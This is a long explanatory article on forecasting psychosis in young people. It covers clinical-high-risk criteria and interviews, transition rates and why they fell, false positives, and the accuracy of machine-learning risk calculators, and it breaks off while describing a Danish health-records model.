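# Acting on AI Forecasts of Mental Illness in People Who Are Not Yet Ill

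## What is a psychiatric forecast, and where did the practice begin?

A psychiatric forecast is an estimate of the probability that a particular person will develop a mental disorder within a stated period. Since the 1990s, specialist clinics have forecast psychosis, a state in which a person loses contact with reality, mainly by interviewing young people who come to them with milder symptoms. Researchers now also train machine-learning models to make forecasts from health records, recorded speech and brain scans.

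Suppose a 17-year-old sees her family doctor about anxiety, which already appears several times in her notes. A program has scored the past two years of those notes, and because the score is over a threshold, the doctor's screen shows a flag for raised risk of a psychotic disorder in the next twelve months. As far as anyone knows, she has never heard voices or held strange beliefs.

The patient is invented, but the program is close to a real one. Marafino, Kline-Simon and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of a machine learning model to identify individuals*, used the records of 406,268 people aged 15 to 29 at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a large American health system. Their model calculates a new score at each primary-care visit, and words such as "anxiety" and "psychiatrist" tend to raise it. The study was retrospective: the team ran the model on visits from 2017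 to 2019 and compared the scores with the diagnoses that followed, so no doctor had to decide how to respond to a flag.

The doctor in the invented case does have to decide, and three acts are involved. The first is the forecast itself. The second is disclosure, in which the doctor tells the girl or her parents her score and what it means. The third is intervention, which could be anything from another appointment next month to a specialist interview, a course of therapy or an antipsychotic drug.

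Making a forecast, telling the patient about it, and acting on it are separate steps. A doctor can bring her back sooner than usual without saying why, or tell her about the forecast and have nothing to offer. The flag can also sit in her record until another clinician finds it three years later, long after the twelve months it covered. Calculating a score takes away some of her privacy, hearing it may change how she thinks about herself, and a drug has side effects whether or not she was ever going to fall ill. A forecast may therefore be good enough to justify a second appointment but far too weak to justify a prescription.

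Forecasting also differs from detection, which means recognising a condition that someone already has. The two are hard to separate in health records. The Kaiser model's target was a first recorded diagnosis, and Marafino and colleagues point out that many people get theirs only years after psychotic symptoms begin. Some of the people the model correctly flagged would therefore already be ill and need ordinary treatment soon.

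### Psychosis, schizophrenia and the first episode

Psychosis usually involves hallucinations (hearing or seeing things that have no outside source) or delusions (false beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence). Schizophrenia, the best known disorder that causes psychosis, is typically long-lasting and also involves withdrawal, loss of motivation and disordered thinking. Bipolar disorder, severe depression and some drugs can also cause psychosis. A first episode, when a person's symptoms first become fully psychotic, most often occurs in adolescence or early adulthood.

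A person can hear voices without being psychotic. Kelleher (2025), in *Annual Research Review*, distinguishes the two by insight: a teenager may hear voices and know that they come from her own mind, whereas in frank psychosis that knowledge is missing. In the studies Kelleher reviews, up to half of teenagers attending specialist mental health services report these milder experiences, and fewer than one in ten young people with unusual perceptions go on to develop a psychotic disorder. Van der Gaag, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *The Staging Model in Psychosis and Preventive Interventions*, describe the passage from one state to the other, which researchers call transition, as a loss of doubt. For example, someone at risk who wondered whether tiredness or drugs explained an odd experience becomes certain that the devil is speaking.

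### How a Melbourne clinic turned hindsight into criteria

Psychiatrists wanted to catch psychosis early long before they had any method for doing so. The term "early psychosis" dates from the 1930s and covered signs such as irritability, moodiness and poor concentration (Rzesnitzek, 2013, *“Early Psychosis” as a mirror of biologist controversies*). Most irritable, moody people never become psychotic, so psychiatrists could recognise these signs as a prodrome, the early phase of an illness, only after the illness had developed.

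The psychiatrists Alison Yung and Patrick McGorry and their Melbourne colleagues used measles to explain the problem in *Prodromes, precursors, and at-risk mental states* (1996). A child with measles has a cough and a runny nose for three or four days before the rash, and during those days nobody can tell measles from a cold. Doctors can identify the cough as the prodrome only after the rash appears. According to *Early intervention in schizophrenia*, doubts about identifying prodromes in advance had already led the American Psychiatric Association to drop its criteria for prodromal symptoms from the 1994 edition of its diagnostic manual, the DSM.

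The Melbourne group stopped asking whether a person was in the prodrome and instead asked whether the person was at raised risk. They modelled this on angina, chest pain that resembles a mild heart attack, shares its underlying disease, and makes a heart attack more likely, though many people with angina never have one. They proposed the term "at-risk mental state" for the psychiatric equivalent. The state may pass, unlike the lifelong risk that comes with a family history. They also hoped someone would find a sign of coming psychosis comparable to Koplik spots, the small white marks in the mouth that let a skilled doctor predict the measles rash. By 2022 nobody had, and clinicians still relied entirely on interviews to judge the risk.

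In 1994 the group opened the Personal Assessment and Crisis Evaluation clinic, or PACE, the first anywhere for people who seemed close to a first episode of psychosis. *Monitoring and care of young people at incipient risk of psychosis* (Yung, McGorry and colleagues, 1996) explains the reasoning behind it. Because mild psychotic symptoms are so common, the clinic also required patients to be between 14 and 25, close to the peak age of onset, and to be seeking help already or have a parent or teacher seeking it for them.

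A person in that group could qualify in any of three ways, which remain the criteria for what clinicians now call clinical high risk (CHR), ultra-high risk or an at-risk mental state. Most people qualify through attenuated psychotic symptoms, which are milder forms of psychotic symptoms in the past year, such as vague suspicion or hearing a murmur but no distinct voice. Others have had brief limited intermittent psychotic symptoms, meaning full psychotic symptoms that lasted no more than a week and went away by themselves. The rest have schizotypal personality disorder (a long-standing pattern of eccentricity) or a parent, sibling or child with a psychotic disorder, and their ability to function has dropped markedly over the year. From 2006, PACE required a fall in functioning for everyone, to avoid treating people who were doing well.

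At first, PACE staff forecast patients' risk, discussed it with them, and helped with the problems that had brought them in, but prescribed no antipsychotics because they wanted to see what happened without the drugs. About a third of these early patients became psychotic within a year, a higher rate than at most later clinics.

### The interviews

Two interviews test whether a person meets the criteria. PACE developed the Comprehensive Assessment of At-Risk Mental States (CAARMS), and a clinic in New Haven followed in 1999 with the Structured Interview for Psychosis-Risk Syndromes (SIPS). According to *The Mini-CAARMS*, the 2006 CAARMS has 60 questions in four groups (unusual thoughts, other suspicious or odd ideas, perception and speech), and the interviewer rates each group from 0 to 6, once for severity and once for frequency. On the SIPS, a severity of 3 to 5 falls in the at-risk range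 and a 6 falls in the psychotic range, according to *Screening of the college students at clinical high risk for psychosis*.

Each interview therefore sets a cutoff on a continuum, and the two cutoffs differ slightly. In *Towards a Standard Psychometric Diagnostic Interview for Subjects at Ultra High Risk*, Fusar-Poli, Cappucciati and colleagues (2016) gave both interviews to 212 people referred to clinics in London and Cambridgeshire by doctors, schools, relatives or themselves. The results agreed for 86% of them. The exception was the group with brief psychotic symptoms. The CAARMS placed 25 people in this group, but 14 of them already met the SIPS criteria for psychosis. All 14 had dangerous or seriously disorganising symptoms, which the SIPS counts as psychosis however briefly they last.

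That is a small number of people, but it matters for forecasting because the same person could be a candidate for prevention in one clinic and a first-episode patient in another. It also affects published transition rates, since people who passed the threshold for psychosis before follow-up began can't be counted as passing it during follow-up. A newer interview, the PSYCHS, uses one threshold for psychosis and one set of symptom ratings, but *Development of the PSYCHS* reports only partial success in merging the definitions of the at-risk state, so the interview covers both definitions.

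### Measuring whether a forecast is any good

Imagine 1,000 young people referred to a CHR clinic, each of whom gets an interview and then three years of follow-up. These figures are invented:

| | Develop psychosis | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 90 | 360 | 450 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 540 | 550 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the whole group who fall ill, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of future cases that the interview flags, 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of everyone else that it does not flag, 540 of 900, or 60%. The flagged girl would care most about the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who fall ill, here 90 of 450, or 20%. The other 360 are false positives.

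The invented interview is quite close to the real ones. Oliver, Arribas and colleagues (2022), in *Prognostic accuracy and clinical utility of psychometric instruments*, pooled 20 clinical samples with 4,819 people and found a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 58% over an average of 34 months. A person's estimated risk rose from the base rate of 9.8% to 19.7% if they met the criteria and fell to 1.5% if they did not, so the interviews are much better at ruling out later illness than at predicting it. It is less clear that they can identify under-18s at higher risk at all. Kelleher cites four studies comparing young people who met CHR criteria with others recruited in the same way, which did not show a significantly higher risk in the CHR group.

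PPV depends heavily on the base rate. If 1,000 people take the same invented interview and only 10 of them will fall ill, it flags 9 of those 10 and 396 of the other 990. The PPV drops to about 2%, although the interview is no worse than before. The base rate is also low in the girl's situation. In the Kaiser records, a psychosis diagnosis followed about 2 in every 1,000 visits, and Marafino and colleagues found a PPV below 3% at every threshold they set.

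Two other measures, discrimination and calibration, describe the scores used to flag people. Discrimination is how well a model ranks future cases above everyone else, usually measured by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The interviews in the Oliver study have an AUC of 0.85, which the researchers class as excellent, but four in five of the people the interviews flag do not become psychotic during follow-up. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match the actual rates of illness, and a model can rank people well even if all its probabilities are wrong. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten of the people it puts at 10% will fall ill.

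### The fight over DSM-5

By the late 2000s, psychiatrists were debating whether high risk of psychosis should be an official diagnosis. The DSM-5 working group on psychotic disorders proposed adding it as "psychosis risk syndrome". Zachar, First and Kendler (2020), in *The DSM-5 proposal for attenuated psychosis syndrome*, list the main objections as too many false positives, antipsychotics for people who would never become psychotic, and stigma. Allen Frances, who had chaired the previous edition, called the diagnosis the "single worst DSM-5 proposal" in Scientific American's *Diagnosis of Early Psychosis Risk Excluded from Psychiatry's Updated Guidebook*.

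Yung, Nelson and colleagues (2010) judged a formal diagnosis premature in *Should a "Risk Syndrome for Psychosis" be included in the DSMV?*, although Yung had helped devise the criteria. The National Alliance on Mental Illness, a large American patient and family organisation, wanted the diagnosis included. It hoped for earlier help and fewer people homeless or in prison, but it also wanted a very high threshold for prescribing antipsychotics, as Gonçalves, Dantas and Banzato (2016) describe in *Values and DSM-5*.

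The working group then renamed the proposal "attenuated psychosis syndrome" and centred the criteria on symptoms that were causing distress or disability at the time. Rajiv Tandon, a member of the group, told Psychiatric News, in *'Attenuated Psychosis' Diagnosis Still Up in Air for DSM-5*, that falling transition rates had forced a rethink. The new criteria were a good reply to the false-positive objection, because a patient who is distressed by her symptoms today needs help whether or not she ever becomes psychotic. But this reply applies only to people whose symptoms a clinician has found, and not to the 17-year-old, who has a flag but, as far as anyone knows, no psychotic symptoms, even mild ones.

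The DSM-5 field trials included too few cases to show whether different clinicians would agree on a diagnosis of attenuated psychosis syndrome. Zachar and colleagues report that everyone then accepted placing it in the section for conditions needing further study. The manual came out that way in 2013, but Frances complained in Psychiatric Times that the syndrome also appeared in the main text as an example under "other specified" psychotic disorders, with a code that clinicians could use for billing. The argument has continued, and Corcoran, Mittal and Woods (2021) called for full status in *Attenuated Psychosis Syndrome Should Be Moved to the Main Section in DSM-5-TR*.

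### Why psychosis is the best test case

Researchers have also built models to forecast bipolar disorder and suicide attempts, but the CHR forecast has been followed by more cohorts and trials than any other psychiatric forecast. The explicit criteria of the 1990s made this possible, because clinics on different continents could recruit roughly the same kind of person and wait to see who became ill. Randomised trials have now tested talking therapies, antipsychotics and fish oil in people at CHR, and van der Gaag and colleagues list many meta-analyses of just one type of therapy. Most of the evidence on what happens when doctors act on a psychiatric forecast comes from CHR research.

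This evidence comes from people in CHR studies, though, who had mostly sought help and whose symptoms a trained interviewer had confirmed. The 17-year-old went to the doctor about something else, and a program flagged her from a population in which psychosis is rare. On present figures, her chance of becoming psychotic is well below that of someone who meets CHR criteria, so the CHR transition rates are better read as an upper limit on her risk than as an estimate of it.

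## How many people judged at high risk go on to develop psychosis?

On average, about a quarter of people who meet CHR criteria develop psychosis within three years. Rates vary widely between clinics, and the average is lower than the one researchers quoted a decade earlier.

*Predicting psychosis* (Fusar-Poli, Bonoldi and colleagues, 2012) combined 27 studies covering 2,502 patients. A later review, *Probability of Transition to Psychosis in Individuals at Clinical High Risk* (2021), covered 130 studies and 9,222 people, and its estimates of the risk of developing psychosis are lower at every follow-up point that both reviews report.

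| Time since assessment | 2012 | 2021, pooled proportion | 2021, survival estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 18% | 9% | 8% |
| 1 year | 22% | 15% | 14% |
| 2 years | 29% | 19% | 20% |
| 3 years | 36% | 25% | 27% |
| 4 years | | 27% | 29% |
| 10 years | | | 35% |

Researchers calculate a pooled proportion at, say, two years by averaging the share of patients who have become psychotic across all studies with a result at that point. Each time point draws on a different set of studies, so the pooled figure can fall over time, although the share who have ever had a first episode cannot fall within the same group of patients. The 2021 figure, for example, is 20% at 18 months and 19% at two years.

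A survival estimate (the Kaplan-Meier method) accounts for people who drop out of follow-up. Suppose a clinic starts with 100 patients. Ten develop psychosis in the first year, and 40 of the others then lose touch. Five of the remaining 50 develop psychosis in the second year. Dividing the 15 cases by the original 100 patients gives a risk of 15%, but this assumes that all 40 missing patients stayed well. The survival estimate counts them only in the first year, when the clinic could still follow them. The risk is then 10% in each year, so 81% of patients (90% of 90%) would stay well for both years, and the two-year risk is 19%.

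The method assumes that people who leave a study have the same risk as people who stay, which may be false. In *Electrophysiological, cognitive and clinical profiles of at-risk mental state*, 34% of 102 patients at clinical high risk withdrew or lost contact within a year, and they had used more cannabis and functioned worse than those who stayed. Seven of the remaining 67 developed psychosis, which gives the study's transition rate of 10.4%.

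Only 114 people were still being followed at ten years in the 2021 meta-analysis, so its 35% figure needs support from other studies. *Outreach and support in South-London (OASIS) 2001—2020* (Fusar-Poli, Spencer and colleagues, 2020) provides a little. It found a risk of 19% at two years, 25% at three and 36.5% at ten among the first 600 patients at OASIS, a CHR clinic in South London. However, the same London group worked on both estimates, and some patients may appear in both. *Predictors and Moderators of Long-Term Outcome of Persons at Clinical High Risk*, a North American follow-up, is finding a lower rate. Among the first 504 people followed up, 18% had developed psychosis, half of them after the original studies had ended.

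Rates in the 2021 review also varied between studies far more than chance would explain. I², the estimated share of this variation that reflects real differences between studies, ranged from 78% to 96%, so the average is a poor guide to the risk at any particular clinic. Rates were lower in groups with more women and higher in groups with more patients who had already had brief, full psychotic symptoms.

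### Why the rate fell

Researchers first studied the decline at PACE, the Melbourne clinic where CHR work began. *Declining transition rate in ultra high risk (prodromal) services* (Yung, Yuen and colleagues, 2007) examined patients who entered between 1995 and 2000. The share who became psychotic within 12 months fell from 50% to 12% over those years, and neither symptom severity nor earlier functioning explained the drop, according to the summary in *Two-Year Clinical and Functional Outcomes of an Asian Cohort at Ultra-High Risk*.

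It matters which explanation is right. If clinics now accept milder cases, the CHR label covers more people who were never going to develop psychosis. If treatment has improved, clinics are preventing some of the cases they predict, and their forecasts may be as accurate as before. If patients are only arriving earlier, just as many will develop psychosis, but later, after the study's follow-up has ended.

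Earlier arrival has the weakest evidence as an explanation for the falling transition rate. *Further examination of the reducing transition rate in ultra high risk* (Nelson, Yuen and colleagues, 2016) used records of 416 PACE patients who entered between 1993 and 2006 and were followed for an average of 7.5 years. The length of time patients had had symptoms before entry did not shorten significantly. Patients with a short history also had lower transition rates than those with a long one, and their rates did not catch up later, as they should have if the clinic had only seen them sooner. Nelson and colleagues think early help may have permanently lowered these patients' risk, though people who arrive after a short history may also be less ill.

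PACE patients' cases did become milder over time. In *Declining transition rates to psychotic disorder in "ultra-high risk" clients* (2016), Hartmann, Yuen and colleagues found that earlier patients had a wider range of symptoms and more disorganised thinking, and more often had an inherited or long-standing risk factor. But when the team retrospectively applied stricter entry criteria to the patients who came after 2000, the transition rate hardly changed. It should have risen if milder cases fully explained the decline.

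Better treatment is another possible explanation for the fall in transition rates. *Has improved treatment contributed to the declining rate of transition to psychosis* (Formica, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 105 clinical files from a specialist CHR service. Later patients had more sessions, including more cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), and after adjustment for these changes, year of entry was no longer linked to transition. This is weak evidence that treatment caused the fall. Therapy increased over the same years, so 105 files can hardly separate its effect from that of year of entry, and a patient who becomes psychotic after two months has fewer sessions as a result. Formica and colleagues conclude that treatment does not fully explain the fall. Randomised trials are needed to establish whether CBT prevents psychosis.

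### Risk before the interview

The remaining explanation is that clinics changed where they look for patients. *The Dark Side of the Moon* (Fusar-Poli, Schultze-Lutter and colleagues, 2015) pooled 11 studies of 2,519 people who were assessed for CHR, including those who did not meet the criteria. Over an average of 38 months, 15% developed psychosis, compared with about 0.1% of the general population.

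A person referred for a CHR assessment therefore has about 150 times the ordinary risk of psychosis before the interview begins. Meeting the criteria then roughly doubles that risk, based on the interview accuracy that Oliver and colleagues calculated. Most of what a clinician can infer from a positive result comes from the person having been referred.

The 15% is an average of figures from 3% to 49%. The highest came from a German study of patients referred to university psychiatric departments by clinicians who were unsure of the diagnosis or treatment, with no publicity and no self-referrals. The lowest came from Singapore, where the researchers advertised widely, including through the armed forces, internet gaming shops and social media, and most referrals came from the general public. Across the 11 studies, whether a service aimed its publicity at professionals or at the public accounted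 for about three-quarters of the variation in risk. Eleven studies is a small number for that kind of analysis, and follow-up times also differed, from nearly ten years in Germany to about two and a half in Singapore.

A person's forecast depends heavily on how common psychosis is in the group being interviewed. Suppose the interviews have the pooled studies' 93% sensitivity and 58% specificity in every setting. In a group where 3% will become psychotic, a person who meets the criteria has about a 6% chance of becoming psychotic. In a group where 49% will, the chance is 68%. The German figures are close to the second result, although that study used a different interview, about subtle disturbances of thinking and perception. The table of studies in *Discriminative validity of Clinical High-Risk Status for Psychosis among help-seekers* lists 77 transitions to psychosis among the 110 at-risk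 patients the researchers traced, or 70%. But 253 patients had met the criteria, so we can be certain only that at least 30% became psychotic.

OASIS is a useful check on this explanation because its transition rate did not fall. In *Why transition risk to psychosis is not declining* (2018), Fusar-Poli, Palombini and Bonoldi compared three periods between 2001 and 2015. Risk rose after the clinic's pilot years and then held steady, both among people who met the criteria and among everyone the clinic assessed. Changes in who referred patients had cancelled each other out.

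Recruiting outside clinics does not always produce very low rates. In *Clinical and Functional Outcomes of Community-Recruited Individuals at Clinical High-Risk for Psychosis*, 12.1% of the high-risk group developed psychosis. Overall, the evidence suggests that recruitment is the main reason rates differ between clinics and probably a large part of why they fell. Better treatment may also have contributed to the fall in Melbourne.

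### The people who do not become psychotic

Most people at clinical high risk never have a first episode of psychosis, but many of them don't get well. *Clinical outcomes in individuals at clinical high risk of psychosis* (Salazar de Pablo, Soardo and colleagues, 2022) pooled 28 studies of 2,756 such patients. After an average of two and a half years, 48.7% of those who had not become psychotic no longer met the criteria for being at risk. Their mild psychotic symptoms, depression and functioning had all improved considerably on average. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of this was due to the clinics, since people tend to seek help when they are at their worst and many would have improved anyway. Depression, motivation and social withdrawal improved no more in patients who stayed free of psychosis than in those who developed it.

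Outcomes look worse with longer follow-up. At OASIS, 79% of the patients who had not become psychotic after six years still had some mental health problem: 28% had mild psychotic symptoms, 45% functioned poorly and 64% had another disorder, most often depression or anxiety. The group was probably only 53 people, since each percentage matches a whole number of people out of 53. In the North American follow-up, 60% of former CHR patients still had symptoms. Psychiatric News (2024) described a Melbourne study of 102 CHR patients who had never become psychotic but remained impaired in the long term. Its leader, Anneliese Spiteri-Staines, pointed out that a service concerned only with psychosis would not have offered them prolonged treatment.

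Most of the other disorders were present from the start. At OASIS, 61.5% of patients who arrived with another disorder had a persistent or recurrent course. New disorders were also common, but no more common than among people the clinic had assessed and found not to be at CHR. So the criteria predict psychosis specifically, while the depression and anxiety are typical of young people who seek psychiatric help.

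The largest study of long-term outcomes is OASIS1000, which Logeswaran, De Micheli and colleagues published as *Predicting long-term poor outcomes in individuals at clinical high risk for psychosis* in World Psychiatry in June 2026. It used the health records of 1,000 CHR patients whom the clinic treated between 2001 and 2024, with up to 21 years of follow-up. By 14 to 18 years, an estimated 64.4% of patients (confidence interval 55% to 74%) had at least one of four outcomes: transition to psychosis, a first course of antipsychotics at the dose for a first episode, a first psychiatric admission (voluntary or not), or suicide.

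The 64% figure is nearly twice the clinic's transition rate at ten years and should not be read as a transition rate. A psychiatrist who knows that a patient is at CHR may be quicker to prescribe an antipsychotic, and the prescription counts as a poor outcome, so some of the 64% may be a result of the forecast.

Logeswaran and colleagues also built a model to predict these outcomes from routine information. Its C-index, the equivalent of AUC for outcomes that arrive at different times, was 0.69. The ideal calibration slope is 1, and a higher slope means that predictions bunch too closely around the average. The model's slope was 1.61, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.48. The team tested the model on parts of the data held back while building it, but all the patients came from one service, so its performance elsewhere is unknown.

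### What is a false positive?

Anyone labelled as at risk who does not develop the disorder within the stated time counts as a false positive, so false positives include people in very different situations.

If a young man meets CHR criteria at 20 and leaves the clinic at 22 without having become psychotic, clinicians can't tell at that point which of three possibilities is true. He may never have been on his way to psychosis, and his odd experiences may have been the common, passing kind. He may have been on his way, but therapy or giving up cannabis prevented it. Or he may still go on to have a first episode at 27.

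The last possibility is not rare. OASIS treats people for up to two years. By then 19.1% have become psychotic, and by ten years 36.5% have. About one in five of the patients who were still free of psychosis at two years became psychotic over the next eight. A study that ended when the clinic's care ended would have counted all of them as false positives. In the 2021 meta-analysis, the rate of new cases levelled off only after four years.

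It is harder to know how many people the clinics helped. Among OASIS patients, 70% received CBT, 46% antidepressants and 39% antipsychotics, so the clinic's transition rate is the rate with treatment. A randomised trial can estimate how many cases treatment prevents. If therapy cut the risk from 20% to 10%, for example, 90 of every 100 treated patients would not develop psychosis, ten of them because of the therapy, but there would be no way to identify those ten.

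Antipsychotics can also distort the count, because a patient taking one may never cross the symptom threshold while the drug suppresses the symptoms. Raballo and Poletti, in *Overlooking the transition elephant in the ultra-high-risk room*, ask whether the falling rates leave out such "functional equivalents" of transition. Including antipsychotic treatment in the outcome, as OASIS1000 does, captures these patients but also counts some who would not have developed psychosis even without it.

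False positives still matter. If everyone who stays well can be counted as a prevented case or a future one, no result could ever show that the criteria pick out too many people. Researchers can avoid this problem by judging the calibration of many forecasts instead of individual cases. A forecast of 20% is not mistaken about a patient who stays well, because it implies that four in five will. Each forecast also has to specify the time period and the treatment, as in "20% within two years, with the usual care", so that researchers can check it.

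### Is transition a real event?

All these rates rest on the assumption that becoming psychotic happens at a particular time. Van Os and Guloksuz (2017) reject this in *A critique of the "ultra-high risk" and "transition" paradigm*. They argue that psychotic experiences vary by degree across the whole population, and that "transition" is the point at which a person's rating passes a cutoff chosen by researchers. They see psychotic symptoms in a young person with depression, anxiety or a drug problem mainly as a sign that the person's illness is likely to go badly. They would replace the search for people at high risk with easily accessible, low-stigma youth services for all kinds of mental health problems.

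They also question whether the CHR criteria predict much. The website Mad in America quotes their comparison of young people who attended the same service. Over ten years, 17.3% of those who met the criteria became psychotic, compared with 14.6% of those with non-psychotic disorders. If that held generally, a CHR interview would add almost nothing to knowing that someone was a patient. But most direct comparisons find a larger difference. In one study in the *Discriminative validity* table, 72 of the 434 people who met the criteria became psychotic within six months, compared with none of the 494 who did not meet them. In another, 89 of the 303 who met the criteria became psychotic over 30 months, compared with 3 of the 135 who did not meet them.

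Van der Gaag and colleagues, who include Yung and McGorry, defend the idea of distinct stages. They concede that the line between stages is arbitrary, but say that the lines between prediabetes and diabetes and between raised and high blood pressure are also arbitrary, and doctors still find them useful. They also argue that symptoms reinforce one another, so a person may change gradually up to a tipping point and then shift quickly into a new state that is hard to leave, as a lake or a climate can. That would make transition a real event even though every symptom comes in degrees.

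The idea of a tipping point is appealing, but the argument for it rests mostly on analogy. Mild psychotic experiences disappear within two years in 84% of people in the general population who have them and in 46% of CHR patients. These figures fit a tipping point, but they would also fit a continuum of severity. Better evidence that the cutoff for psychosis is meaningful comes from a North American study cited in *Clinical prediction model for transition to psychosis*, in which 27 of 33 CHR patients who had developed a psychotic disorder still met the criteria for psychosis a year later. The sample is small, but we would not see this result if people drifted back and forth across the cutoff. That may be enough for forecasting, as long as anyone comparing two rates checks that both used the same cutoff.

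### The first episodes that clinics never see

A clinic can forecast only for the people who come to it, and most people who develop psychosis never do. Ajnakina, Morgan and colleagues (2017), in *Only a small proportion of patients with first episode psychosis*, looked at 338 people from two London boroughs who had a first episode between 2010 and 2012. The OASIS clinic had seen 14 of them (4.1%) while they were at risk. Another 41 were already psychotic when they came to the clinic. Burke, Thompson and colleagues (2022), in *Proportion and characteristics of young people in a first-episode psychosis clinic*, found that 13.7% of first-episode patients in Melbourne had attended the CHR clinic.

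Part of the reason is that psychosis can start quickly or without earlier symptoms. In the London study, 44% of the patients who had never been to the clinic became psychotic within a month of the first noticeable change in their behaviour, which leaves little time for a referral. Van der Gaag and colleagues cite a review that found an earlier phase of symptoms in 78% of first episodes, so about a fifth may have had no earlier symptoms for a clinic to detect. The other reason is that CHR clinics require people to seek help. Of the London patients who had never been to the clinic, 45% first reached psychiatric care through emergency services and 18% through the police, courts or prisons. Fewer than half of this group were born in the UK, compared with 10 of the 12 clinic patients whose birthplace was recorded.

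Ajnakina, David and Murray (2018), in *'At risk mental state' clinics for psychosis*, concluded that the clinics were an idea whose time had come and gone. They argued that even a perfect preventive treatment would prevent few cases if only the clinics' patients received it. Epidemiologists call this the prevention paradox, in which most cases of a disease can come from the low-risk group because that group is so large. Van der Gaag and colleagues reply that doctors still treat high blood pressure even though most heart attacks happen to people without it. They want better referral and screening within mental health services, alongside measures for whole populations, such as preventing childhood abuse.

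*Enriching ultra-high risk for psychosis cohorts* raises another possibility, that the share is low because people whose psychosis the clinics prevent are never counted among the first episodes. This can't explain much of the London gap. OASIS took on roughly 25 CHR patients a year from the two boroughs, or about 50 over the study period. Even if all 50 had been heading for psychosis and the clinic had prevented it in all but those 14, it would have reached only about 13% of the people who were going to fall ill.

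The same gap is the strongest argument for scoring health records, because a model can score people who would never go to a CHR clinic. But it would have to score many people to find each case. The two boroughs have about a quarter of a million residents aged 16 to 35, so the 338 first episodes amount to roughly one person in 750 over two years.

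## How do AI systems forecast psychosis, and how accurate are they?

AI systems forecast psychosis by comparing a new patient with earlier patients whose outcomes are known. Researchers give a program information about a few hundred or many thousand people, including who later became ill, and the program calculates how much weight to give each piece of information. Most of these models have a discrimination between 0.64 and 0.80, which means that, given one person who will become ill and one who will not, they give the first a higher score 64 to 80% of the time. Most of the people they flag do not become ill during follow-up.

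A model usually predicts better for the people it was built on than for anyone else, because some of the patterns it learns are accidents of that group. Researchers therefore estimate how well it would work on new people, and the easiest way is to reuse their own data. In cross-validation, they hold out part of the data, build the model on the rest, score the held-out people, and repeat until everyone has been held out once. In bootstrapping, they draw many random samples from the data, rebuild the model on each one, and measure how much worse it does on the full group than on the sample. External validation, which tests the model on patients from somewhere else, is a harder test, and not all the models below have had it.

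### Interviews and cognitive tests

The first calculator of its kind came from the second phase of the North American Prodrome Longitudinal Study (NAPLS-2), according to *Recent Updates on Predicting Conversion in Youth at Clinical High Risk*. *An Individualized Risk Calculator for Research in Prodromal Psychosis* (Cannon, Yu and colleagues, 2016) used data on 596 people at eight research sites in the United States and Canada. All of them met the SIPS criteria for clinical high risk (CHR). Their average age was 18.5, and 84 became psychotic within two years.

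The team chose eight predictors from earlier research before looking at their own patients' outcomes, because choosing them from the same data would have fitted the model to chance patterns in that group. The eight were age, a combined rating of unusual thoughts and suspiciousness, a word-list memory test, a test of mental speed, recent decline in social functioning, stressful life events, childhood trauma, and psychosis in a parent, sibling or child. The team then used a proportional hazards regression to estimate how much each predictor multiplies a person's rate of becoming psychotic. Like the survival estimates for transition, this method accounts for people who leave a study early.

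Unusual thoughts and suspiciousness were the strongest predictors, followed by social decline and poor verbal memory. Stress, trauma and family history made almost no difference. Having a close relative with psychosis raises a person's risk almost tenfold compared with the general population, but the study admitted only people at high risk, and family history may not help predict which of them will develop psychosis.

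After bootstrapping, the model had a C-index of 0.71. Based on the published percentages, a clinic using a threshold of 20% predicted risk would have flagged about 199 of the 596 people, of whom 56 became psychotic, and missed the other 28 cases. With a threshold of 40%, it would have flagged 31 people, of whom 15 became psychotic, and missed 69 cases. The false positive counts are probably a little too high, because 232 people who had not become psychotic left the study within two years.

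Two other groups have tested the calculator on their own patients. *Clinical prediction model for transition to psychosis* reports an AUC of 0.79 among 210 people in the United States and 0.63 among 200 in Shanghai. Both tests left out trauma and stressful life events, but these added so little in the original study that leaving them out can hardly explain the poorer result in Shanghai. The calculator works only for people who have already met the SIPS criteria, so it could not score the 17-year-old at the family doctor's, because nobody has interviewed her.

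*Clinical prediction model for transition to psychosis*, from 2025, used far more patients. The team gathered individual data from 26 studies and could use 20 of them to build the model. Those 20 covered 2,909 people at CHR, of whom 359 developed psychosis within 12 months. Clinicians and service users in focus groups checked that the candidate predictors would suit an ordinary appointment. The team then used logistic regression, which estimates how each predictor changes the odds of an outcome, and removed the weakest predictors one by one until three ratings remained: disordered thought content (unusual or suspicious ideas), disorganised speech, and general functioning.

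Each extra point on the 0-to-6 scale for thought content multiplies the odds of psychosis by 1.32, and each extra point for disorganised speech multiplies them by 1.21. Functioning is scored from 1 to 100, and each extra point multiplies the odds by 0.97, so a person who scores 20 points lower than another has about 1.8 times the odds.

The model's discrimination was 0.68, no better than the NAPLS-2 calculator's, although it was developed from four times as many cases. The reason is that its three ratings were similar in people who became psychotic and people who did not. The median rating was 4 in both groups for thought content and 2 in both for disorganised speech. Average functioning was 47 in one group and 53 in the other, on a scale where patients typically differed by about 13 points. Any weighting of these ratings would probably separate the groups poorly, because more patients make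 the weights more reliable but don't add information beyond what the interview collected.

Treatment complicates the forecast too. The team kept treatment in the model whether or not it predicted psychosis, but treatment status was unknown for 72% of the patients. In a separate analysis, people taking antipsychotics had 1.7 times the odds of becoming psychotic, and people having CBT had about half the odds. These figures don't measure the effects of treatment, because clinicians probably prescribed the drugs to patients who already seemed close to psychosis, and people who could attend therapy may have been doing better to begin with. The model's probabilities therefore apply to patients receiving a mixture of care that was not fully recorded. The team has so far tested the model only by bootstrapping, but is recruiting a new British group that should include at least 100 transitions to psychosis.

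### Health records

Other models use health records and need no interview. Researchers built one from the records of the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services, which cover about 1.3 million people. It used data from 24,449 patients aged 15 to 59 who were being treated for conditions other than schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. For the day before each outpatient appointment, the model estimated the patient's chance of a first diagnosis of either disorder within five years. It made no estimates for a patient's first three months with the service, when a psychiatrist might already be assessing them for one of the two.

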